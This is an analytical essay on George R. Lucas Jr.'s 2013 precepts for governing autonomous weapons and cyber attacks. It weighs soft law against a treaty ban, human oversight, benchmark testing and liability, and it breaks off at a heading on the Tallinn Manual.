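# George R. Lucas Jr.'s precepts for governing new military technologies

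## Why Lucas preferred shared norms to a new treaty

George R. Lucas Jr. is a philosopher who taught ethics at the U.S. Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School. In 2013 he published eleven precepts for developing and using autonomous military systems. Campaigners were by then asking governments for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons outright. Lucas thought such a treaty would do harm, and he offered the precepts as norms that armed forces, engineers and manufacturers could adopt without a treaty.

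According to Sandstrom, who profiled him for the honour society Phi Beta Kappa, Lucas graduated in physics from the College of William and Mary in 1971, began graduate work in physics at Northwestern University, then switched to philosophy and took his doctorate in 1978. When he wrote the precepts, he held a professorship at the Naval Postgraduate School and a chair in ethics at the Naval Academy's Stockdale Center, so he was writing from inside the institutions that would have to work under any resulting rules. He later spent a year at the Naval War College and became president of the International Society for Military Ethics. *George Lucas*, a profile by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), lists his books on military anthropology, cyber warfare and military ethics in general.

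### Terms and setting

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how wars are fought. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns two of its rules. Distinction requires armed forces to direct attacks only at military targets, not at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Armed forces add their own rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how their members may use force. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether any new weapon would break international law. The United States never joined that protocol but reviews its weapons anyway.

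A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. Soft law consists of stated principles or norms, such as codes of conduct, that guide behaviour but are not legally enforceable.

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. This closely follows the wording of a U.S. Department of Defense directive of November 2012, whose definition the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman adopted in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They pointed out that a few such systems already existed for missile defence, including the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, all with human operators who could override them.

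Most of the public argument, though, was about drones. People flew these aircraft from a distance and still fired every weapon themselves. In *Automated warfare*, a companion article to the precepts, Lucas described an "enormous outpouring" of writing on military robots between 2007 and 2013. Most of it dealt with armed aircraft such as the Predator and the Reaper, which the United States used to kill selected adversaries. By late 2012, close to one in three U.S. Air Force aircraft was remotely piloted, Anderson and Waxman noted in an earlier essay for the Hoover Institution, although that count included many tiny surveillance drones. Lucas complained that the dispute over targeted killing had obscured both the separate question of what robots as such should be allowed to do and their less controversial work, such as dismantling roadside bombs.

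Calls for a ban grew over the same period. In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called for a treaty against the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon directive appeared the same month. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman later dated the start of the high-profile public debate to those two documents. Two months after they appeared, the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed classing lethal autonomous systems as *mala in se*, means of war that people regard as evil in themselves. Meanwhile, cyber attacks, from those on Estonia in 2007 to the Stuxnet worm, had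 raised similar doubts about whether the existing rules were still adequate.

### The 2011 article on governing military robots

Lucas took the idea of soft law from an article he had co-written. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby et al., 2011) set out the options for overseeing robots that could kill without human control. Its eleven authors included Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, as well as a retired brigadier general and a Navy arms-control lawyer. Another was Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, who had argued that machines might one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do.

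Marchant and colleagues considered treaties at length. They showed that existing agreements restrict different things. The Biological Weapons Convention bans acquiring the weapons at all, while the protocol on blinding lasers forbids using and trading them but not developing or stockpiling them. A robot treaty could adopt any of these restrictions. But arms-control treaties reach non-state groups only indirectly, and states can decline to join or can withdraw. Treaties also take years to negotiate, are hard to enforce, and are even harder to amend as the technology changes. Marchant and colleagues therefore judged that "at least in the short term" treaties might not be practicable, and they turned to soft law, which they defined as seeking to establish "substantive principles or norms without creating enforceable legal requirements".

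They described four mechanisms. Codes of conduct were the most familiar, and their best example was the guidelines on genetic engineering that scientists drew up after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. The U.S. National Institutes of Health turned these into conditions for its grant recipients in 1976, and scientists around the world largely complied. Under transgovernmental dialogue, officials from different countries meet regularly and coordinate policy without a treaty. In the Australia Group, for example, officials from 41 nations agree on a list of materials useful for chemical and biological weapons, and each nation then controls exports of them under its own law.

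Confidence-building measures are steps, often exchanges of information, that reduce suspicion between states. The paper's example was the Biosafety Clearing-House, a web portal where governments post risk findings and regulatory decisions on biotechnology products. For robots, the paper suggested a limited moratorium on deployment, or shared technical work on how to verify a future agreement. A framework convention commits its members to little beyond meeting each year and negotiating further protocols, which each state can choose whether to ratify. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began this way and gained force later through the Montreal Protocol.

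Every one of these examples depends in some way on enforceable law. The Asilomar guidelines became enforceable when a funding agency adopted them, the Australia Group works through national export regulations, the Clearing-House exists under a protocol to a United Nations convention, and the Vienna Convention is itself a treaty (the authors called the framework convention a hybrid). The examples are decent evidence that soft law can work as a beginning or a supplement, but much weaker evidence that it can work alone.

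Marchant and colleagues acknowledged that soft law is less binding than a treaty and often less specific. Anyone can write a code of conduct, and in synthetic biology the U.S. government and two industry bodies had produced three competing ones. Codes have no rank order, so nobody could tell which took precedence. Marchant and colleagues suggested that the main benefit of a code may be the conversations people have while drafting it. They thought a code would probably not be enough to ensure the ethical use of lethal robots, but could be a "starting point of an eventual treaty".

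### Lucas's argument in 2013

In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, Lucas (2013), a professor of ethics, began by complaining that the language of morality had made the debate worse. Some people use "ethics" to mean their own or their culture's intuitions about right conduct, others mean good outcomes, and others mean obeying the law, so they talk past one another. Engineers and officers conclude from this that ethicists are technophobes who want to stop their work. Lucas proposed to drop the question of whether a machine could be moral. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical", he wrote. He argued that people need the systems to work safely and reliably, within the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, which are requirements an engineer can design to and test.

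His companion article illustrates this with an unmanned submarine that is tracking a rival's vessel near disputed islands when the vessel flees into a marine sanctuary closed to military craft. A human commander would have standing orders to contact headquarters for clearance or break off the pursuit. Programmers can give the machine the same instruction without settling whether it has a conscience. The example is persuasive, but it is an easy case. Lucas called such missions "highly scripted", and there are no civilians in the water. Anderson and Waxman, who shared his general outlook, thought engineers were "a long way off" from building machines that could judge proportionality in places full of civilians. There, the instruction to obey the law gives engineers much less guidance. Lucas also did not manage to avoid moral language, since several of his precepts depend on whether a mission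 is "morally justifiable".

Lucas called proposals to outlaw research, design and manufacture "premature, ill timed, and ill informed", and said that they did not reflect the concerns of most of the people they would affect. He accepted that the Human Rights Watch report was well intentioned but found it weak on technical detail. He also feared that its proposed treaty would hold back robots for disaster relief, which the organization did not want to prohibit. This objection has some force against a ban on development, which Human Rights Watch wanted, but much less against a ban on use alone. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that states can write a ban of the second kind.

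Lucas's larger worry was enforcement. He argued that the states and organisations "with little current regard for international law" would reject a ban, and that no one could make them comply. If the worst offenders openly ignored the ban, others would learn that international rules are optional, so it would damage respect for law in general as well as fail at its own task. His essay gave no example of a weapons treaty that had done this, and the record is mixed. The United States, China and Russia were all outside the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Yet Anderson and Waxman, who also opposed a new ban, conceded that many people considered that treaty quite successful, and that the prohibition on poison gas had held up with "very considerable effectiveness" through the twentieth century.

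Lucas did not think the absence of a ban would leave a gap. He argued that a machine has no beliefs or intentions, so it cannot commit a war crime and it makes no sense to ask how to punish one. He held that existing criminal and regulatory law already covers people who design, build or use such machines recklessly. For this he cited the 2011 article by Marchant and colleagues, who were much more hesitant. His footnote refers to their survey of arms-control treaties, not their discussion of liability, where they wrote that a programmer who failed to make a robot recognise a white flag *might* be answerable. They also concluded that the existing principles, being ambiguous and of uncertain legal status, were unlikely to constrain lethal robots adequately on their own. This is probably the weakest point in Lucas's argument, because his case for doing without new law depends on existing law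 being sufficient.

Lucas thought the remaining task was to write down what people already agreed on. He believed that the years of dispute had produced emergent norms, meaning standards of conduct that practitioners come to share through their own activity and reflection on it. His precepts were an attempt to state these norms clearly, so that others could say whether the statement was correct, how widely people held the norms, and what was missing. He expected corrections and said he did not want to pre-empt legislators. He credited Asaro, one of the founders of ICRAC, with the precept against leaving the decision to kill solely to a machine, which is some evidence for the agreement he claimed. But he had no survey showing that governments or armed forces accepted the rest, and the two camps disagreed about whether anyone should build these weapons at all.

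Lucas presented this as an application of the 2011 article, and he did follow its method, but he went much further on treaties. Marchant and colleagues had left every option open, said that several could be combined, and saw a code as a bridge to something firmer. Lucas proposed soft law *instead of* "unenforceable treaties" and concluded that codifying the emerging consensus would protect people better than "rival attempts at legal regulation". He sometimes limited the claim to "this juncture", which leaves room for a treaty later. But his argument about respect for law isn't limited to the present, since lawless states that would ignore a ban in 2013 might equally ignore it in 2033. Lucas (2023) continued this line of work in *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies*, where he examined how engineers and soldiers could strengthen the voluntary constraints of their own professions,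 alongside existing law.

### Anderson and Waxman's version

Anderson and Waxman reached a similar conclusion with a more political argument. They agreed that a ban would do little to restrain the states most likely to build autonomous weapons. They also raised a problem of definition that Lucas said little about. Automation arrives in small steps. A robot first points out a target and waits for a person to fire; a later version fires unless the person vetoes it; a later one still asks for permission only when it expects civilian harm above some level. There is no obvious point at which the weapon becomes autonomous, so negotiators would struggle to agree on what they were prohibiting. And if such machines eventually proved more precise than soldiers, more civilians would die under a ban.

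As an alternative, they proposed that the Pentagon work out its own standards for designing and testing these weapons, explain them in public as far as secrecy allowed, share them with allies, and then bring them into wider discussion. A possible model was the *Tallinn Manual*, in which experts convened by a NATO centre set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. They argued that this had to happen soon, before international expectations settled on either a ban or no limits at all. They openly appealed to the national interest, saying it was better for the United States to set the standard than to let others set it. In their view, shared norms would also make joint operations with allies easier and make it diplomatically harder for adversaries to sell or use unlawful systems.

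Lucas expected to find the norms in what practitioners and critics already accepted, whereas Anderson and Waxman wanted a leading military power to develop them and persuade others. Anderson and Waxman were also less opposed than Lucas to binding rules as such. They counted treaty rules among international norms, and they objected to a treaty that merely regulated the weapons mostly because they thought it would come too early and go out of date.

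Neither account easily explains why a government that would ignore a treaty would respect a code. Lucas could best answer that emergent norms describe conduct the parties already find acceptable, and so need less enforcing, but such norms may also require very little of the states that worry people most. Anderson and Waxman relied on reputation, but breaking a treaty can also damage a state's reputation. They also admitted that defence officials would tend to disclose little or nothing, and that outsiders may be unable to check compliance when the relevant facts are deep in a weapon's computer code.

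## The eleven precepts for autonomous weapons

Lucas wrote the first six precepts for people who use military robots and the other five for people who design, make, test or buy them. In summary, they are:

1. Mission legality: a lawful and morally justifiable mission remains so when only the technology changes, unless a treaty bans the new weapon, it causes unnecessary suffering, or it is evil in itself.
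2. Unnecessary risk: those who send soldiers or security agents on such a mission owe them every possible reduction in risk.
3. Moral asymmetry of adversaries: nobody owes the opponents a fair fight or equal technology.
4. Greatest proportional compliance: those carrying out the mission must use the available means that promise the closest compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.
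5. The modified Arkin test: a machine may work alongside people or replace them if its users can show that it obeys the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances.
6. Nondelegation: nobody may leave the decision to attack with lethal force solely to a machine without human oversight, and the human operators stay accountable for the attack.
7. Due care: developers and manufacturers must comply rigorously with Precepts 1 to 5. Work done in good faith, with rigorous testing, counts as lawful and justifiable.
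8. Product liability: where errors happen despite due care, product liability law applies, with full compensation for wrongful injury, death or damage.
9. Criminal negligence: makers who disregard the precepts, on purpose or through culpable ignorance, face prosecution for war crimes, criminal negligence or reckless endangerment.
10. Benchmarking: testers must set numerical benchmarks of human performance in advance, for the expected conditions of use, and the machine must meet or exceed them.
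11. Orientation and legal compliance: everyone who develops, makes, buys or uses such systems for military purposes must attend at least eight hours of training on the precepts and sign a copy.

Lucas described the version then forthcoming in the Amsterdam Law Forum (2014) as similar to this one. The precepts also cover "domestic security" operations, and in *Automated warfare* Lucas discussed border surveillance, drug interdiction and police work alongside combat. His later Routledge book has chapters on automated warfare, naval robots, and defence industries and their engineers. In it, he argued that the norms of engineering and the military already oblige their members to avoid recklessness and criminal negligence. Lucas wanted codes of conduct aimed at the individuals who work on these weapons, an emphasis that also appears in *Ethics for Military Engineering* (2019), the University of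 Bath's announcement of a lecture that year.

### From permission to duty

The boldest claim in the list is that armed forces will sometimes have a duty to use autonomous machines. Suppose a commander can send either a crew or a machine on a lawful mission. Precept 2 requires the commander to reduce the crew's risk as far as possible, which favours the machine. Precept 4 requires the commander to choose the available means that will follow the law most closely. If tests show that the machine would do this better than the crew, both precepts favour the machine, and nothing else in the first five precepts favours the crew. Lucas concluded that using the machine is then "not merely legally permissible but morally required". He was building on the work of the philosopher Bradley Strawser, who argued in 2010 for a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft.

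A machine that only matches people passes the test, and commanders may use it. They have a duty to use a machine when it is expected to both improve compliance and reduce risk to people. These two aims can conflict. Soldiers who walk up to a building to check who is inside may spare the civilians there, but they expose themselves to an ambush. Precept 2 requires "every possible" reduction in the soldiers' risk and Precept 4 requires the closest compliance with the law, but Lucas did not say which takes priority.

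The derivation also assumes that obeying the law of armed conflict is a good enough measure of acting rightly. Eggert (2022), in *Handle With Care*, questioned this use of the law as a criterion for when deploying autonomous weapons is morally permissible. Precept 1 also treats replacing a pilot with reliable software as only a change of technical means, and much of the critics' disagreement is with this assumption. Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, two founders of ICRAC, have argued that the laws of war make demands on the person who decides to kill. If they are right, a machine acting without such a person cannot comply with those laws, however few mistakes it makes.

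Precept 3 responds to the popular objection that it is unfair to fight people with machines. Lucas thought this objection confused war with a sporting contest. But he worded the precept for a justified side facing opponents engaged in "presumably illegal" activities, and his examples were the Taliban, al-Qaeda and drug cartels. In a war between two states, both governments would claim to be the justified side.

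### Arkin's argument for the test

This matters only if machines can pass the Arkin test. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin gave six reasons why they eventually might. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors than a soldier, and it feels no fear or anger. It can avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. In a mixed team, it could report violations by its human colleagues, who might behave better if they knew this.

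Arkin also thought the human standard was low. He cited a 2006 report by the U.S. Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for hurting or killing an innocent noncombatant, 60% of the marines and 45% of the soldiers did not say that they would.

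These numbers are alarming, but they aren't the benchmark Lucas needed. "Mistreatment" in the survey included kicking someone or damaging property without need, so the 10% is not an error rate for decisions to shoot. The survey also measured failings such as anger and callousness, which a robot would not have, while a robot is most likely to fail by mistaking a civilian for a fighter. Arkin listed that problem as unsolved and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. He was also less hostile to a treaty than Lucas was. In *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community’s Responsibility* (2011), he said he was "not averse" to banning lethal autonomous systems outright. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he judged that ethical software for the battlefield was probably "a decade or two away", meaning roughly 2027 to 2037.

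Part of the difficulty is that the law of armed conflict is not written like programming instructions. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) identified three obstacles to a machine following abstract rules: the rules are of different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them may require reasoning about the situation as a whole. He thought that meeting even a modest standard of legal compliance would take ambitious research.

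### Human oversight and the unmanned submarine

Precept 6 is hard to reconcile with the duty derived from Precepts 2, 4 and 5, since autonomous weapons by definition attack without further human action. If "human oversight" means that a person must approve each attack, Precept 6 rules out using such a weapon autonomously, and the duty can only be to use supervised machines. If it means that a commander sets the mission and accepts responsibility for it, the precepts are consistent, but Precept 6 forbids very little, since somebody launches every weapon. Arkin used "in the loop" in this loose sense in 2017, when he said that a human remains in the loop because commanders define the mission.

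Between these extremes, a person might watch the machine and be able to stop it. Lucas did not say which arrangement he meant. Official language has been similarly vague. The Pentagon directive, as quoted in Hammerton's *LAWS Need Laws*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook called the popular standard of "meaningful human control" useless, and possibly harmful, unless it is defined further. The same criticism applies to "human oversight", and it matters more here because Precept 6 is the main restraint on the duty to automate.

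Lucas's submarine example does not settle the matter. He imagined a crewed vessel as the command centre for several unmanned ones, each following much the same decision tree that a human captain once would have: search, find, report, then carry on or return. If its quarry entered a marine sanctuary, an unmanned vessel would contact headquarters for instructions or break off.

Lucas helped to design software for this kind of mission. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) modelled a robot's control system on the command structure of a naval vessel. The lowest level steers and runs the engine. The middle level navigates, avoids obstacles and tracks the robot's surroundings, while the top level chooses the next goal, as a commanding officer would. It bases this choice only on whether the current goal has succeeded, has failed, or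 can no longer be pursued without breaking an ethical constraint. Each result leads to a fixed next step. A mission with five goals, none of them repeated, therefore has at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of results, few enough for people to check every one before launch. A senior mission specialist can then approve the orders and accept legal responsibility for errors in them.

A highly scripted mission suits Lucas's view because the relevant legal fact is a boundary on a chart, known in advance, and stopping is always safe. Robert McGhee, one of his co-authors, said in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (2016) that such constraints were already possible and need not wait for advances in artificial intelligence. The example supports that claim, but Precept 6 doesn't apply to it, because the submarine is on a surveillance mission and never decides to attack anyone.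 The exhaustive check also covers only the logic of the top level. The middle level could still misidentify the vessel it is following, and the mission would then go wrong even if the script ran correctly.

For less scripted weapons, even the logic may be opaque, and nobody can list its branches and approve them one by one. At a May 2025 symposium described in the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, many of the technical specialists admitted that they could not yet fully explain how such weapons will decide to kill.

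### Harder cases at sea

Lucas later examined armed naval robots with Sparrow, who was on the other side of the general debate. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, expected that if robots could ever satisfy the rule of distinction, they would do so first at sea. There are fewer civilians there, and sonar and radar can separate warships from other vessels better than cameras can separate fighters from civilians on land. Even so, they found four cases that remain hard:

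- A robot has to tell an enemy warship from a neutral one, which may depend on the ship's past movements and threatening posture as well as its type.
- It has to recognise a surrender, which a crew may signal with lights or flags.
- It has to notice when a ship is too badly damaged to fight, even if the crew cannot signal.
- It has to judge whether a merchant ship is carrying troops or otherwise helping the enemy's war effort, although it probably cannot stop and search the ship.

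The second and third cases depend partly on whether the robot is classified as a weapon or a vessel. If a ship surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. Firing from a warship on an enemy that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. So a robot that counts as a weapon, like the torpedo, may not need to recognise a surrender, but a robot that counts as a vessel does. Treating the robot as a weapon becomes less convincing the longer it roams before attacking, and Sparrow and Lucas doubted that a delay of days would be acceptable.

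Lucas and Sparrow thought proportionality was a harder problem than distinction. The legal rule counts only harm to civilians, but they thought ethics also gives weight to the lives of enemy combatants. Their example was an attack on a base full of soldiers who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows that the soldiers' side has agreed to surrender the next day. A machine that measured only legal compliance, as the Arkin test does, might allow such an attack. Damage to the marine environment also counts, and wind, waves and tides make it hard to predict. Sparrow thought such judgments would stay beyond machines for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thought machines' potential to judge proportionality better than people was an important part of their promise.

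They also left open how good a machine has to be. They considered the argument that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, so it is not enough for a machine to make no more mistakes than people do. The philosophers Simpson and Müller argued against such a strict standard. They held that some malfunctions in a robot's use of lethal force could be permissible, given a widely accepted view of when people may impose risks on others. This seems the better view if the attack would happen anyway, because rejecting the more accurate machine would then cause more deaths. It is less helpful if having the machine leads to attacks that would not otherwise happen. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged that this concern about military robots had some justification.

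The duty to take precautions raises a more serious problem for the test. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to their own people. A crewed submarine may be excused from surfacing or using active sonar to identify a target, because either could get the crew killed. An unmanned submarine has no crew to protect, so Sparrow and Lucas suggested that the law might require more of it, perhaps even that it wait for human authorisation before every attack. On the strongest version of this argument, fully autonomous attacks would be unethical. They noted the reply that losing the machine could endanger friendly forces who depend on it. Still, a benchmark based on what crews do when their lives are at risk could be too low for a robot, especially if, as Arkin hoped, it can risk holding fire.

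A machine that referred decisions to a human when the risk of a mistake was high would satisfy Precept 6. Sparrow and Lucas pointed out that this only works if the machine can estimate its own risk of error more easily than it can identify the target. It also requires communication, which is difficult under water, and a submarine that transmits may reveal its position. The underwater environment is therefore one of the worst for supervising robots, although Lucas thought they had the most promise there.

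Autonomous weapons could restrict freedom of navigation even if the chance of an accidental attack were tiny, because merchant captains might refuse to enter waters where the weapons operate. Sparrow and Lucas found a partial precedent against this worry. The American CAPTOR mine, which launches a torpedo when it detects the sound of an enemy submarine, had been in use since 1979 without much international protest. But it is moored in one place, does not target surface ships, and had not killed any civilians.

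### What a benchmark can show

Precept 10 turns the Arkin test into something engineers can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that trained crews wrongly classify a civilian vessel as a target in 2% of realistic exercises, and that a navy wants 95% confidence that its robot does better. A robot with a true error rate of 2% would have a 0.98ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error. That chance first falls below 5% at 149 trials, so the robot would need to complete 149 trials without an error, or 236 if the test plan allowed for one error. If the benchmark were 0.1%, it would need 2,995 trials without an error.

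A simulator can handle those numbers, but the trials must be independent. Running the same software 149 times through the same simulated strait, in the same weather, mostly shows that the software is consistent. The trials have to be a fair sample of the situations the robot will meet, and the result holds only for that kind of situation. Precept 10 accounts for this with benchmarks "under the conditions of anticipated use", but an enemy has good reason to create conditions that nobody anticipated, for instance by disguising warships as fishing boats. A software update may also invalidate the old results. A flaw in shared software could affect the whole fleet at once, whereas one confused captain endangers only the targets of one ship.

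The navy would also need a benchmark for missed targets, because a robot that never fired would make no mistaken attacks. Someone would first have to establish how often human crews make both errors when doing the same task under the same conditions.

### Liability of makers and users

Lucas wanted clear consequences when a machine fails, with compensation if its makers were careful and prosecution if they were not. Existing US law makes that compensation doubtful. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors against state-law claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it alone knew about. Precept 11 could strengthen this defence, because under it procurement officials would write the performance benchmarks into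 contracts. A manufacturer that met them could say that it had built what the government ordered.

The immunity for combat is even broader. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), under the rule that the government is not liable for the combat activities of its forces in wartime. Product liability law would therefore offer little to many of the people Lucas had in mind in Precept 8, unless legislators changed it.

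Precept 9 has a similar problem with the International Criminal Court, where Lucas proposed to try individuals for the "willful commission of war crimes". The court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. For a disproportionate attack, the accused must have launched it knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. An engineer who skipped a safety test through culpable ignorance would not usually meet that standard. The statute holds military commanders responsible for some crimes they should have known about, but this covers crimes by forces under their command, not product failures. A voluntary code also cannot add crimes to the court's list. It is more realistic to prosecute individuals under domestic negligence and manslaughter laws, although these differ from country to country.

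These precepts therefore need more support from binding law than Lucas's general case for soft law suggests. Precept 11 is the easiest to put into practice, because a defence ministry could make the training a condition of its contracts.

Two drafting faults add to the uncertainty. Precept 7 requires makers to comply with Precepts 1 to 5 but omits Precept 6, on human oversight. Read literally, it would let a company build a weapon that gave its operators no means of oversight and still have its work count as lawful and justifiable. Yet Precept 9 punishes makers who disregard "these precepts", apparently including Precept 6, so the company might be punished for work that Precept 7 permits. Precept 8 refers to due care "as defined in Precept 6", although Precept 7 defines it. Both references would be correct if the rule on human oversight were removed and the later precepts renumbered, so Lucas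 may have inserted that rule after numbering the rest. Precept 7 should refer to Precepts 1 to 6, and Precept 8 should refer to Precept 7.

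## How Lucas extended the approach to cyber weapons

Lucas expected most of his precepts to extend by analogy from robots to cyber attacks, non-lethal weapons and the enhancement of soldiers' abilities, though some, such as the Arkin test, make sense only for autonomous machines. The philosopher Randall Dipert had argued that cyber war made the traditional moral and legal rules inadequate. Lucas thought this was an exaggeration and that people could work out the limits on cyber weapons by reasoning from more familiar cases.

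### When a cyber attack is justified

In a footnote to the 2013 article, Lucas gave six conditions for a cyber attack. The attacker must have a compelling reason, must have made every reasonable effort to settle the dispute, and must expect further delay to make matters worse. The attack must be aimed only at military targets and do no more damage than is proportionate to the threat, and the attacker must make every effort to spare noncombatants and their property. Lucas adapted these conditions from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how states may fight.

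Lucas had applied an earlier version to four real attacks in *Permissible Preventive Cyber Warfare* (2011), a talk at Oxford. In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of its capital to a military cemetery. Attackers, presumably Russian, then disabled the country's banks and websites by flooding them with traffic. Lucas thought the attack met none of his conditions, because moving a memorial is no cause for war, the attackers had not exhausted the alternatives, and the victims were civilians.

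Lucas approved of two cases in which cyber attacks supported conventional military operations: Israel's attack on Syrian air defences before it bombed a suspected reactor in 2007, and the attacks on Georgia that accompanied Russia's invasion in 2008. He said both had followed long negotiations and hit only military targets. This was too generous about Georgia, where the attacks also disrupted news sites and banks.

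In 2011 Lucas had a narrow just cause in mind: stopping an adversary from doing something highly destructive, such as building and using a nuclear weapon. By 2013 he required only a "compelling reason", a much broader standard.

### Stuxnet compared with an air strike

The fourth case was Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. The malware took over the Siemens controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. It also spread to computers in many other countries, but Lucas stressed that it stayed inert unless it found Siemens equipment running an array of exactly 984 centrifuges.

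Suppose a government would be justified in bombing Natanz. Precept 1 extends that justification to malware, and Precept 4 then requires the government to use whichever weapon would comply more closely with the law. Bombs would probably kill workers and might release toxic uranium gas, whereas Stuxnet killed nobody. Lucas concluded that in such a case using the more discriminate and less destructive weapon, presumably the cyber weapon, is "not merely" permitted "but obligatory".

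The argument works only if both weapons would achieve the same result. Lucas stated this qualification for non-lethal weapons, but it also applies to the duty to use cyber weapons. Stuxnet wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges, which Iran replaced, and estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the same site. If bombing would set a programme back by five years and malware by one, the precepts provide no way to determine how much extra delay would justify the extra destruction.

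The cyber weapon must also be available. In his Oxford talk, Lucas discussed why the United States had apparently decided against a cyber attack on Libya's air defences before NATO began bombing in 2011. One explanation was that nobody had had time to build a weapon for that target. The other was that the Americans had a suitable weapon but did not want to reveal it for such a minor purpose, since it would probably work only once. If the second explanation is right, Precept 4 seems to require a government to give up a valuable secret to spare some enemy radar crews, and Lucas did not say whether he would accept that.

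More fundamentally, bombing Natanz in 2010 may not have been justified at all. Lucas acknowledged that people normally regard preventive wars as unethical and illegal. Precept 1 can only extend an existing justification to a new weapon, so if bombing would have been wrong, Stuxnet needs a separate defence. In the talk, Lucas based one on conditions from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allowed states to strike first against a serious threat when other efforts have failed and waiting would make things worse. Lucas thought these conditions could cover a preventive cyber attack that harmed no civilians. But he assumed that the centrifuges belonged to an illegal weapons programme. Iran had declared the plant as a civilian one, and international inspectors were monitoring it, so the claim that Stuxnet hit a purely military target is open to dispute.

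Lucas was aware that weapons like Stuxnet might make war more tempting. If a cyber attack does little physical harm, a government may turn to it first instead of as a last resort. Comparing Stuxnet with an air strike makes the malware look misleadingly good if the government would otherwise have continued with sanctions and negotiations.

Ralph Langner, a German security expert who helped analyse Stuxnet, thought the attack was reckless for another reason. The code had spread to computers around the world, where less skilled attackers could study it and reuse it against ordinary industry. Lucas replied that a weapon like Stuxnet takes years of work, perhaps hundreds of experts, and access to the same hardware as the target, including centrifuges too large for a teenager's bedroom.

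This is a good answer to the fear that a teenager or a small terrorist cell could build another Stuxnet, but it does little to address the fear that attackers, including states, will reuse parts of such weapons. In 2017 the makers of the WannaCry ransomware, whom Western governments identified as North Korean, used an attack tool stolen from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA). They disrupted hospitals without needing the knowledge of centrifuges that Stuxnet required. Under Lucas's own proportionality condition, a government should count the risk of reuse as part of the expected harm before it releases a weapon.

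### How norms emerge from practice

Lucas gave his fullest account of where rules for cyber conflict come from in *Ethics and Cyber Warfare* (2017). He started from Aristotle's idea that people who share a practice and some notion of its purpose learn by trial and error what counts as doing it well. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had revived this approach, and Lucas called him the book's main intellectual guide. Lucas acknowledged that MacIntyre rejected the way the book applied it.

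In cyber conflict, the practitioners are the people who plan and carry out the attacks. They try something, see how their adversaries and others react, and reflect on which reasons for breaking the normal rules were better or worse. Over time they come to share expectations about what is acceptable, which lawyers may later write down. Lucas thought most of the international law of conflict had developed this way. He argued that people comply more readily with principles they have worked out themselves than with rules imposed by outsiders.

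Lucas's main historical example was Cold War espionage. *State Sponsored Hacktivism and the Rise of ‘Soft’ War* (2017) describes how rival intelligence services came to share an understanding about prisoner exchanges, the treatment of captured agents, and limits on killing, without holding summits or publishing a code. The example makes it plausible that enemies can restrain themselves without a treaty. But the spies themselves benefited most directly from this understanding. It is less obvious why cyber warriors would develop norms to protect people outside their community, such as hospital patients and bank customers.

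How states behave also doesn't establish how they ought to behave. Lucas raised this problem himself in *Prospects for Peace in the Cyber Domain* (2019), where he asked how a historical process could make a norm valid. Part of his answer came from Immanuel Kant, who wrote that even a race of devils could live under law if they were reasonable. Clever adversaries may choose a less destructive attack because it is less likely to provoke a harsh response, and so behave roughly as morality requires. This explains how restraint could begin among people who don't care about morality, but not why they should keep to it when a more harmful attack would serve them better.

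### Why he thought the Tallinn Manual had failed

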